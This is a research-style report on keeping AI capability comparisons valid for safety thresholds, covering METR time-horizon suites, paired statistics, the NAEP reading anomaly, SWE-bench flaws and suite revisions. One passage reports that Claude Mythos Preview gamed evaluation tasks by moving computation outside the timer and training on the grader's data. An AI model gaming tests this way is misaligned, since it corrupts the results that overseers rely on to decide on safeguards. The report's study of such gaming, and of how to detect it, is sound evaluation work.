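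Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection. They checked their longer tasks for 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources, novelty or a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But on tasks shorter than an hour, the success rate rose by about 40 points between early 2023 and 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half of the suite.

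This is good evidence that messiness lowers scores without slowing the trend, but only within the range tested. No task had more than 8 of the 16 messiness features, and Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Thresholds for AI research are about this kind of work. METR adds that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration.

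The objection has little effect on a comparison of two models on the same tasks, because length and kind are mixed in the same way for both. It matters more when someone takes a two-week horizon to mean that a model can take over any two-week job. Google avoids some of this confusion in its hacking tests by scoring the 13 new challenges separately. They differ in kind from the old ones because each chains together several stages of an attack, and a combined difficulty scale would have hidden that difference.

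### How many tasks a stratum needs

Testers can report results by difficulty level without making the overall average less precise, but they need more tasks if each level's score is to be informative by itself. If they divide 100 tasks into five levels of 20, the standard error at a 50 percent success rate rises from 5 percentage points for the whole set to 11 for each level. AISI's historical subset has 18 technical non-expert tasks, 25 apprentice tasks, 19 practitioner tasks and only 8 expert tasks, though expert tasks matter most for the strongest models. With 8 tasks, the standard error can reach 18 points, and a single task changes the score by 12.5 points.

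Measuring high reliability takes far more tasks. METR estimates that a 99 percent time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each time band. Simple arithmetic gives a similar number. A model that fails one task in a hundred has a 74 percent chance of passing 30 tasks in a row, so 30 straight passes are little evidence of whether it is that reliable. Its chance of passing 300 in a row is only 5 percent.

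Those tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors. If 2 percent of them were broken, even a perfect model would score 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would be zero. METR's original suite had about 170 tasks in total. Filling one eight-hour band with 300 tasks, each with a single successful human attempt, would take 2,400 hours of skilled work, nearly as much as the 2,529 hours of human attempts in Kwa and colleagues' entire study. Most developers could more realistically aim for three or four broad difficulty levels, with most of the tasks at the levels where the old and new models differ.

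### What to report, and which stratum matters

A developer that reports by difficulty level should give readers enough to recalculate the comparison for themselves:

- how it defined difficulty, and whether it sorted the tasks before seeing the models' results
- the number of tasks in each stratum and the domains they come from
- both models' success rates in every stratum, with intervals, including strata that the new model has almost saturated
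- the number of attempts, the token limit, and whether one success in many attempts counts
- how many tasks each model always solves and how many it never solves
- the weights behind any average, and the average under at least one other plausible set of weights

The most useful difficulty level depends on which attackers the threshold concerns. For a threat from novices, it is the level containing the easiest work that the attack requires and novices cannot do alone. Until a model passes at that level, its results on harder tasks hardly matter, and once it passes, testers have to move up a level. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on virology troubleshooting and on evading checks on DNA orders to assess whether it could help people with little expertise. It used tests of creative biology and computational biology to assess whether the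 model could speed up research by advanced or state programmes. Higher scores on the first group of tests would be weak evidence about whether a model could speed up such research.

The threat also determines how reliable the model has to be. A hacker who can retry easily and see immediately whether an attack worked may need only one success in a hundred attempts, so Google's rule of counting any success suits that case. When mistakes are serious and hard to notice, METR suggests that a model would need to succeed at least 98 percent of the time for automation to be worthwhile, and a 50 percent horizon would greatly overstate what people could hand over to it.

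A model reaches Google's threshold for automating AI research if it can fully replace any team of Google's researchers working on AI capabilities, at comparable cost. Only the longest and messiest tasks test this directly. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on five research engineering tasks, each designed to take a human expert about eight hours, and the model scored well below the alert threshold. A low score on tasks this short is good evidence that a model cannot replace a research team, but a near-perfect score would not show that it can, because a team's work includes projects that last for months.

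## Test suites that are held fixed

Rerunning old models and matching tasks by difficulty both repair a comparison after the test has changed. A held-fixed suite makes the repair unnecessary. It is an evaluation suite whose tasks, scoring and conditions stay frozen, so that later models take the same test as earlier ones. Its owner has to freeze six things:

- The tasks, with the files and software they use. The research institute Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, because those are the ones it has validated on its own systems.
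- The scoring code, including any AI model that grades answers.
- The harness. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the institute significantly upgraded its harness for this test in February 2026, so its scores from before and after share tasks but do not come from a held-fixed suite.
- The budgets of time, tokens and context.
- The number of attempts, and the rule that turns them into a score. On some of Anthropic's AI research tasks the score is the best result from several attempts.
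- The rules for excluding runs, for instance after a crash, a refusal or an attempt to cheat. A tester who decides this after seeing the scores can move the result either way.

Both public and private test suites can be held fixed. Anyone can rerun a public test years later, but developers can also train on it, deliberately or not. A private test is harder to train on, but its owner can alter it without outsiders noticing. The SWE-bench team's public leaderboard comes close to fixed conditions. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes how the team ran the current models through the same small agent program instead of relying on scores from the developers. That program may suit some models better than others, but it does not change between them.

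### Why the same tasks give a sharper comparison

Suppose an old model solves 50 percent of 100 tasks and a new one solves 60 percent. If the models took different tasks, drawn at random from one large pool, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4)/100) = 0.07

or 7 points. The 10-point lead is then only 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. If both models took the same 100 tasks, part of the error cancels. With a correlation of 0.6 between their results, the standard error is

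√((0.25 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.6 × √(0.25 × 0.24))/100) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 points, and the same lead is 2.3 standard errors. Testers who used separate samples would need about 250 tasks per model to match that precision.

A correlation of 0.6 means that, of the 100 tasks, both models solve about 45, neither solves 35, only the new model solves 15 and only the old one solves 5. All the evidence about which model is better comes from the 20 tasks on which they differ. If each model is tested on a separate sample of tasks, nobody can tell which tasks they would have agreed on.

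Statisticians call this a paired comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls the gain "free", because even unrelated models tend to agree on which questions are easy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends pairing for evaluations in general. A correlation of 0.6 is a reasonable assumption, since Kwa and colleagues found an average of 0.73 between models on METR's tasks.

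Pairing, which means giving both models the same tasks, makes false alarms rarer. Suppose a rule requires a full assessment when a new model leads the old one by 10 points, and both models would solve half of all such tasks in the long run. With 100 separate tasks for each model, the rule would trigger a needless assessment about 8 percent of the time. With the same 100 tasks for both, it would trigger one about 1 percent of the time. To get this benefit, a developer has to store each model's result on every task, because the correlation between the models' results can't be calculated from their averages alone.

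The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but they are often related. In the original SWE-bench, 850 of the 2,294 problems come from a single project, Django, so 100 SWE-bench tasks provide less information than 100 independent ones. Miller gives a version of the formula for grouped tasks. Published standard errors may still be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software understates standard errors by 40 to 60 percent. If that applied to the example, the true standard error would be between 7 and 11 points, too large to support a 10-point lead.

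### The reading anomaly of 1986

The same problem arose in school testing decades earlier. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested reading in national samples of American children since 1971. Between 1984 and 1986, scores fell steeply for 9- and 17-year-olds but rose slightly for 13-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) quotes NAEP's director as saying that if the drops were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem". Other tests had shown no similar decline, so NAEP withheld the results.

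Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected changes in how NAEP had run the test, but could not estimate the effect of those changes from their data. An outside panel reviewed the case in *Report of the Technical Review Panel on the 1986 Reading Anomaly* (Haertel, Forgione and colleagues). Most of the panel blamed the test, according to *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988). Students had taken it 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984 and had answered more background questions. One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, argued that the decline was real and that schools had caused it, partly by teaching less phonics. Haertel, who chaired the panel, replied that curricula do not change that fast. The existing data could not settle the argument,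 because both the students and the test had changed.

In 1988, NAEP therefore gave samples of students both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, concluded that the most likely cause of the anomaly was that the 1986 test had put questions from 1984 in a different context. Their advice was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." According to *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), the researchers still found a slight decline in 1986 that they did not fully understand, and NAEP again left that year out of its trend.

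Reusing old test questions can still give misleading results. Zwick (1992) attributes a drop in scores partly to changes in the order and context of questions. An AI developer that keeps its tasks but rewrites the instructions around them takes the same risk.

Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* explains that NAEP separated two programmes after the anomaly. The main assessment could follow changes in what schools teach, while the long-term trend assessment kept the same booklets, procedures and definitions of student groups. For many years it even kept the same tape recordings that set the pace for students. NAEP describes the principle as "the precise replication of past procedures." The trend test is still in use. In 2026, officials used it to report that the average score of 13-year-olds had fallen by 7 points in reading and 15 in mathematics since 2012, according to Chalkbeat's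 *New NAEP scores offer optimism for younger students* (2026).

The two tests do not always show the same trend. Beaton and Chromy (2010), in *NAEP Trends*, put both on the same scale and found that elementary mathematics scores had risen by 1.48 points a year on the main assessment but only 0.78 on the trend test. The tests differed in content, timing and the groups they sampled, so the gap has no single obvious cause. The reading trends did not differ significantly.

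A question can come to measure something different even if its wording stays the same. Kolen retells Zwick's example of a science question about acid rain that became easier over time, probably because the news had covered the subject and not because students knew more science. Test content can also become outdated. The goals published in 1970 for the first NAEP mathematics test included calculating with a slide rule. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, records that NAEP dropped its science trend test after 1999 because the questions were badly out of date.

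### Saturation of Anthropic's AI research suite

NAEP's scores move by a point or so a year on a 500-point scale, so a frozen test can stay useful for decades. AI tests stop being useful much sooner. Recent models pass almost all of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic dropped the tasks scored from 0 to 1 because they no longer distinguished one model generation from the next. The tasks it kept are mainly ones where a better solution can always improve the score, such as making code faster. On the forecasting task, a lower score is better.

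| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Level Anthropic links to human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× = 40 hours |
| Forecasting (error) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | below 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Speeding up model training | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | above 4× = 4 to 8 hours |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | above 12 = 4 hours |
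| Writing a compiler | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% = 40 hours |
| Second internal suite | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 | none given (pass mark 0.6) |

Mythos Preview has the best result on all six tasks with the standard harness, which is good evidence of a real advance. The table is much less useful for measuring smaller steps, since Opus 4.6 beats Opus 4.5 on three tasks and does worse on the other three. It also cannot show how far Mythos Preview is from the threshold, because most of the human equivalents stop well below the model's results.

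Scores without a maximum avoid saturation, but they are awkward to use as triggers. On the first task, Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. A 50 percent rise in the score therefore represents a fivefold rise in human time in that range, but a quite different rise lower on the scale.

Mythos Preview also gamed these tasks in two ways that Anthropic had not seen in them before. When asked to speed up training, it moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed section, so the timer recorded almost no time. In the forecasting task, it found the data the grader used and trained on it. Anthropic excluded runs like these and had people check every run that set a best score.

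Frozen scoring code would have given both tricks high scores. But if testers patch the code, the new model takes a slightly different test from the old ones. Testers can avoid most of this problem by writing a general exclusion rule beforehand, such as "no credit for using the grader's data", and keeping full records of every run. When a new trick appears, they can search the old models' runs for it and apply the same rule to every model.

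### Leakage and errors in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified became unreliable for other reasons. Each problem requires a model to change a program so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from 1,699 problems from open-source projects. Three experts reviewed each problem, and OpenAI kept 500. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, so OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

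OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the audited problems, or about 82, which is 16 percent of the whole set. Some hidden tests, for example, required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. If all the flawed problems were impossible without inside knowledge, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most about 84 percent.

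The models' training data contained some of the answers, though. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a parameter, recalled from the software's release notes, that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and each reproduced details it could only have learned in training. Thirty-one problems are 6.2 percent of the set, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. Leakage may not explain that gain, since earlier models may have solved some of the same problems, but nobody could rule it out from the scores. OpenAI stopped reporting the test and advised other developers to do the same.

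Errors and leakage distort comparisons differently. Both models fail an impossible problem, so such problems shrink the measured gap but do not reverse it. If 16 percent of problems are impossible, a 10-point lead on the sound ones becomes an 8.4-point lead overall. A memorised answer helps only the model that memorised it, and could put a weaker model ahead. Leakage is therefore the greater danger to a relative trigger, while errors alone could keep every model below an absolute cut-off of 90 percent.

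Errors are also easier to repair, because testers can delete a faulty problem from every model's stored results and still have a paired comparison. But they should look for faults across the whole suite. OpenAI audited problems that o3 tended to fail, so deleting only the faulty ones among them would raise o3's score more than the score of a model that failed different problems.

Moving to a newer test did not solve the problem for long. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. If all of those tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 70 percent, so models must have passed some of them, partly because some tests were too weak to catch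 incomplete work. Such errors raise scores, and an audit that examines only failures would miss them.

A suite without these defects could still lose relevance. Lee expects a growing gap between the abilities testers can measure and the abilities people care about. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview below its AI research threshold mainly because staff who used the model every day did not find it close to replacing the company's researchers.

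### A small secret core

NAEP's two-track design suggests a way to limit these drawbacks. Developers could keep changing their main suites to follow new abilities and threats, while a small set of tasks hidden from them stayed fixed to measure change. They could not train on the hidden tasks, and they could freely repair everything else. Much already depends on safety triggers. Kolen argues that if the same became true of NAEP scores, teachers would teach to the test, but that this would affect a separate trend test less than the main one.

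The core can be small because the comparison is paired. Under the earlier assumptions, 100 tasks are enough to detect a 10-point difference, and 400 are enough to detect a 5-point difference. The tasks need to vary widely in difficulty and include many that no current model can do. Otherwise, the core could saturate within a year, as SWE-bench Pro nearly did.

Ho (2022), in *Measuring Change in a Changing World*, argues that even school tests should not be frozen permanently, because a fixed reference set is "destined to break" as content and context change. He would replace questions gradually, much as the consumer price index eventually replaced rotary phones with mobile ones, and guarantee comparisons only within a moving window of four to eight years. For AI, the window might cover a few model generations, which is enough for a rule that compares a new model with the last one assessed.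 A moving window is less suitable for a rule with a baseline fixed at a past date, because the comparison has to span every replacement since then. Ho can also accept some drift in what a score means because NAEP never reports on individual students or schools, whereas a decision under a safety framework concerns a single model.

A developer that holds the core can easily test unreleased models, but outsiders would have to trust it not to tune its models to the tasks. An outside evaluator or a government institute would be more independent, but its tasks would normally have to pass through the developer's servers. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private questions on Claude Fable 5 for this reason. An outside holder would need either a binding promise from the developer to delete the records or a copy of the model on machines that the holder controls.

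Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. OpenAI found dozens of flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified even though experts had already checked it. OpenAI later used AI agents for much of its audit of SWE-bench Pro, but using them to audit a secret core would expose the tasks to another model. The safest course is to have a second team of people audit the core before its first use.

Frequent use would make scores on the core less reliable even if no task leaked. Suppose a developer runs 100 tasks on ten equally capable versions of a model, each of which would solve half of such tasks on average. If the results have a correlation of 0.6, the highest score will on average be about 5 points too high and the lowest about 5 points too low. The developer could report the highest score to impress customers, or the lowest to stay below a threshold. The holder can prevent this by testing only one version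 per release, chosen before testing, and by not telling the developer which tasks the model solved.

The holder should also set the conditions for retiring the core before the first run. It could retire the core when a model solves 90 percent of it, or when models do much better on it than on freshly written tasks of the same difficulty, which would suggest a leak. NAEP applies a similar check to individual questions and removes those whose difficulty has shifted sharply. At retirement, the holder can run the old core alongside its successor, as NAEP did when it modernised its trend test in 2004, and then publish the old tasks so that outsiders can check past results. Publishing tasks earlier leaves fewer secret ones to reuse. NAEP released about half its reading questions after the first assessment and never used them again, and its shrinking stock of secret questions was one of the reasons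 it needed a redesign in the 1980s.

A framework that uses both a fixed core suite and a changing one has to specify which result triggers safeguards. At the rates that Beaton and Chromy measured in elementary mathematics, a 10-point rise would take about 7 years on NAEP's main assessment and 13 on its trend test. Letting either suite trigger safeguards would bring them sooner but cause more false alarms, while requiring both would delay safeguards until scores on the slower suite reached the threshold.

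## What happens when a test suite is revised

Test suites in regular use rarely stay unchanged for long. Their owners replace them after finding faulty tasks or when models come close to solving everything, and the new suite then gives the same models different scores. In January 2026, METR replaced its first time-horizon suite, Time Horizon 1, with Time Horizon 1.1 and published enough detail to show how this happens. It also stopped running its tests on Vivaria, software it had built in 2023, and moved them to Inspect, an open-source alternative from AISI.

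The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73, removed 15 and altered 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. Only 102 of the original tasks were unchanged, and they make up less than half of the new suite. Tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for strong models more precise. The top of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had successfully timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and had to estimate the length of the other 26.

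METR retested 14 of the 33 models that had old estimates. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Others had been far from the frontier when they were released, so new results would hardly have affected the trend.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
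|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The revision also changed how the models compare with one another. On the old suite, the later version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57 percent longer than the earlier one, but on the new suite the two are practically equal. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's on the old suite and is 1.5 times as long on the new one. With GPT-5 as the baseline, a rule requiring a full assessment whenever the horizon doubled would have applied to Opus 4.5 on the old suite but not on the new one.

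### How new tasks change the apparent pace of progress

For models released since 2023, the horizon's estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for selecting them.

Revising a test suite can change the measured pace of progress as well as the measured level, even when the models stay the same. Suppose an old model has a horizon of 4 minutes and a model released 960 days later has one of 256 minutes. That is six doublings, or one every 160 days. If the revised tasks are harder at every length and halve both horizons, there are still six doublings and the pace is the same. If they are harder only at short lengths, the old model's horizon drops to 2 minutes while the new one's stays at 256. There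 are then seven doublings, or one every 137 days.

METR's revision had a similar effect. The time horizon doubled 5.7 times between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 on the old suite, and 6.5 times on the new one. About four-fifths of that increase comes from lowering the estimate for GPT-4, a model almost three years old, from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. The rest comes from raising the estimate for Opus 4.5 by about half an hour. Estimates as short as GPT-4's are also sensitive to the choice of statistical model, which Fithian found matters most for AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. These horizons lie in the range where task difficulty barely rises with task length. Some of the re-estimated horizons fell outside METR's original 95 percent intervals.

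METR reported that the doubling time since 2019 was 196 days both before and after the revision. But the revised trend combines new estimates with old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. If the new tasks would have lowered those three estimates as they lowered GPT-4's, the trend understates the effect of the revision.

The old suite implied tenfold growth a year for models released since 2024, with a doubling time of 109 days. The new suite shortened that to 89 days. Some readers took the revision as news about AI. The post *METR Time Horizons* described faster estimates of progress as the most relevant news from the update, but it put current growth at about tenfold a year, the rate the old suite had already implied.

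Changing the mix of tasks can move a level much further than it did here. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* examined how well the model does when it must answer without writing out its reasoning. Adding fake longer tasks to the data cut the estimated horizon from 150 minutes to about 19.

### Separating the tasks from the infrastructure

METR changed the tasks and the testing software together, so it could not tell from the new estimates alone which change had moved them. It therefore ran five models on the old tasks with both testing programs, Vivaria and Inspect, and three of those models on the new tasks with both. All horizons below are in minutes.

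| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

The new tasks raised o3's time horizon by 23 percent with Vivaria and by 53 percent with Inspect. Switching the software from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 17 percent on the old tasks and raised it by 3 percent on the new ones. METR concluded that the software switch explained a relatively small share of the changes overall.

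That conclusion does not hold for every model. GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks fell by a third when only the software changed, about as much as it fell when only the tasks changed. METR compared success rates task by task and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, probably because its prompts and tools suited them slightly better. Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third with Inspect, but the same comparison found no significant difference in its success rate. Noise can evidently move a horizon that far, so developers should not assume that every shift in a single model's estimate has a specific cause.

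### Why overlapping intervals are weak evidence of agreement

METR pointed out that the new estimates "generally lie within the confidence intervals" of the old ones. This is a very lenient test because the old intervals were wide. GPT-5's ran from 68 to 281 minutes, so its estimate could have doubled or halved and stayed within it. Even so, the new estimate for the later GPT-4 was 3.6 minutes, below the old interval's lower bound of 4.0 minutes.

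The intervals are this wide because they describe how much an estimate would vary if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks. But METR kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, 115 of them with the same definition. For a simple average score, chance differences between two suites that share this many tasks would be about half to two-thirds as large as between two separate suites. The 55 percent rise is therefore a sign that the new tasks measure something slightly different, though it would be unremarkable between separate suites. METR makes the same point about the pace of progress. The new doubling time of 131 days lies just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but that interval does not account for the shared tasks.

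A better check is to draw many random selections of tasks, calculate a model's old and new horizons from each draw, and see how much the ratio of new to old varies. If the ratio is nearly always above one, the revision raised the model's estimate, and chance is a poor explanation for the increase. This check can be done with stored results for every task, without new runs.

### Choices in the analysis

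A change in statistical method can change the estimates even when the tasks and software stay the same. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted each model's curve of success against task length. A penalty term had made the curves too shallow, which overstated the horizons of strong models and understated those of weak ones, and so exaggerated the gap between generations. The correction cut recent models' estimates by up to 20 percent and affected earlier ones less.

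Opus 4.5 has therefore had three published horizons: 4 hours 49 minutes on the old suite, 5 hours 20 minutes on the new one, and about 4.9 hours when Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recorded METR's data in October 2026. The first and last figures are close partly by luck, because the old-suite estimate contains the mistake too.

METR also tried out other reasonable analyses. They made the most difference to Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon.

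| Analysis | Opus 4.6's horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 h |
| Same steepness of curve for every model | a little over 8 h |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |

The second row is the strangest because improving the model's record shortened its horizon. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. If a strong model fails a few of them, the best-fitting curve is shallower and crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length.

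Using the same steepness for every model predicted results on unseen tasks better than any other method METR tried, which is a good argument for the lower figure of about 8 hours. The adjustment for task lengths is much less certain. METR estimates that 80 percent of its guessed task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length, and with errors this large, the longest guesses are likely to be too high.

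The last row is in effect a small revision of the suite. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, and leaving them out changed most models' horizons by no more than 10 percent but lowered Opus 4.6's by 40 percent. Nearly all of that drop came from five AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the result just shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. Opus 4.6's horizon is about 2.4 times that of Opus 4.5 on the full suite but only about 1.3 to 1.6 times on the private tasks, so whether it met a trigger set at a doubling would depend on those few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar point about the earlier suite, which had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered, so one or two extra successes noticeably lengthened a horizon.

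All these figures for Opus 4.6 lie within its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of method. But many of the alternative methods that shorten the 50 percent horizon lengthen the 80 percent horizon, in some cases doubling it. A developer should therefore choose its method in advance, along with the weights behind any average.

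The estimated pace of progress is less sensitive to the analysis than the horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the final estimates. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. This fits the example of the 4-minute and 256-minute models, because an error that multiplies every horizon equally does not affect the doubling time, although an error that differs between short and long tasks does. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would cause an error that differs in this way.

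### At the edge of the range, and the newest suite

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, declined to take Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate literally, since the suite had few very long tasks and many of their human completion times were guesses. METR issued its warning about estimates above 16 hours in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so there is very little data on where such a model starts to fail. A result above 16 hours can support a finding that Mythos Preview has passed a threshold of a few hours, but it cannot show how far the model is ahead of Opus 4.6.

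The suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 extends the range. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is faster than the 131 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2023, but slower than the 89 days it gave for models since 2024. Determining whether growth has sped up or slowed requires results for the same models and the same period on both suites. Fithian also warns that difficulty is not guaranteed to keep rising with length as steadily on longer tasks as it has so far.

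For one of its new open-ended tasks, designing an evaluation, METR graded models against a bar. Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar", whereas every model of a year earlier had been clearly below it. The earlier models' results give the new task a baseline from the start, which is a good reason to report such tasks separately. Faisal also cites calculations by the investor Ramez Naam from companies' internal data, which put the 80 percent horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as high. If a future revision replaced many of the tidy tasks with work of this kind, every model's horizon could fall sharply without any model having become less capable.

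### A procedure for revising a suite

METR took many of the steps a careful revision requires, and the gaps in its comparison suggest the rest. A developer or evaluator whose test suite informs a safety threshold could proceed as follows.

1. Write down what the suite should cover, including the mix of subjects and lengths, before choosing new tasks. Otherwise the mix drifts towards whatever tasks happen to be ready.

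2. Keep a block of unchanged tasks at every level of difficulty. If only easy tasks survive, they can't show whether the scale has moved for the strongest models.

3. Retest the models that decisions depend on: the last one fully assessed, those closest to a threshold on either side, and at least one from each period in the trend. A full evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, so retesting everything is rarely practical. Old models should come first, because they may disappear. METR managed to run an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks, with the old software, before OpenAI withdrew them.

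4. Change one thing at a time, or run a few models on all four combinations of old and new tasks and old and new software. These models should include weak and strong ones from more than one developer, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet responded so differently. A change in the statistics needs no new runs, so the evaluator can apply it to every stored result on both suites at once.

5. Publish both series for a period, with version numbers and a dated list of changes. METR's page still offers the old and new series, and its log records the March correction. During this period, every new model should take both suites. A developer should also announce the revision before it has results for the next model, so that nobody can suspect it of changing the test to avoid a threshold.

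6. Restate each threshold on the new scale before using it to judge a new model.

The last step is to decide what the threshold meant. Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards at a horizon of three hours (180 minutes). GPT-5's horizon was below this on METR's old suite, at 138 minutes, and above it on the new one, at 214 minutes. If the developer chose three hours because of the harm a model could do with tasks of that length, the threshold should stay at three hours. In that case, the new suite, which is the better one, shows that GPT-5 had already crossed the threshold and the safeguards are late.

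If the developer instead chose three hours as a margin above a model that had proved safe, it should convert the threshold to the new suite. The five retested models in the table with horizons of around an hour or more scored 23 percent higher on average on the new suite, which turns 180 minutes into about 221. GPT-5 is then just below the threshold on both suites. But depending on which of the five models is used for the conversion, the new threshold could be anywhere from 193 to 279 minutes. If a new model scores in that range, the developer should also test it on the old suite and treat the threshold as crossed if the model reaches it on either suite.

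## Testing conditions: same setup or best effort

A developer that keeps the same test suite across models still has to decide how to run it. It should give the old and new models the same harness, budget and elicitation if it wants to measure how much the new one improves. If it wants to know whether the new model is dangerous, it should draw out as much of the model's capability as it can, which usually takes a setup adapted to that model.

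The two approaches can give very different scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its highest effort setting, scored 62.7 percent with a standard harness and 98.6 percent with one that uses OpenAI's features for managing context. The standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes for itself. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

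### The argument for each approach

The argument for fixed conditions is that a relative trigger depends on how much the model has changed. Testers can attribute a difference in scores to the models only if everything else is the same, so they should hold the harness, budget and elicitation constant.

The weakness of a fixed harness is that its results hold only for that harness, which can suit one model generation better than another. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 performs better in simulated computer networks when the harness uses compaction, which condenses earlier work to free up context. If an older model gained less from compaction, a fixed harness without it would understate the progress between the two models. A harness designed around the new model could instead handicap the older one.

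The argument for best effort is that a capability threshold concerns the harm people could do with a model, and a test under worse conditions than an attacker's understates that harm. Serious attackers will pick a good harness, spend heavily and retry, and they can keep improving their methods after the model's release. Testers should therefore use the most effective setup they can find.

Best-effort tests of two models are rarely equally thorough. If testers spent a week on the old model and a month on the new one, or became more skilled in between, part of the difference in scores comes from their extra time or skill. Best-effort testing also has no natural stopping point, because there is always something else to try.

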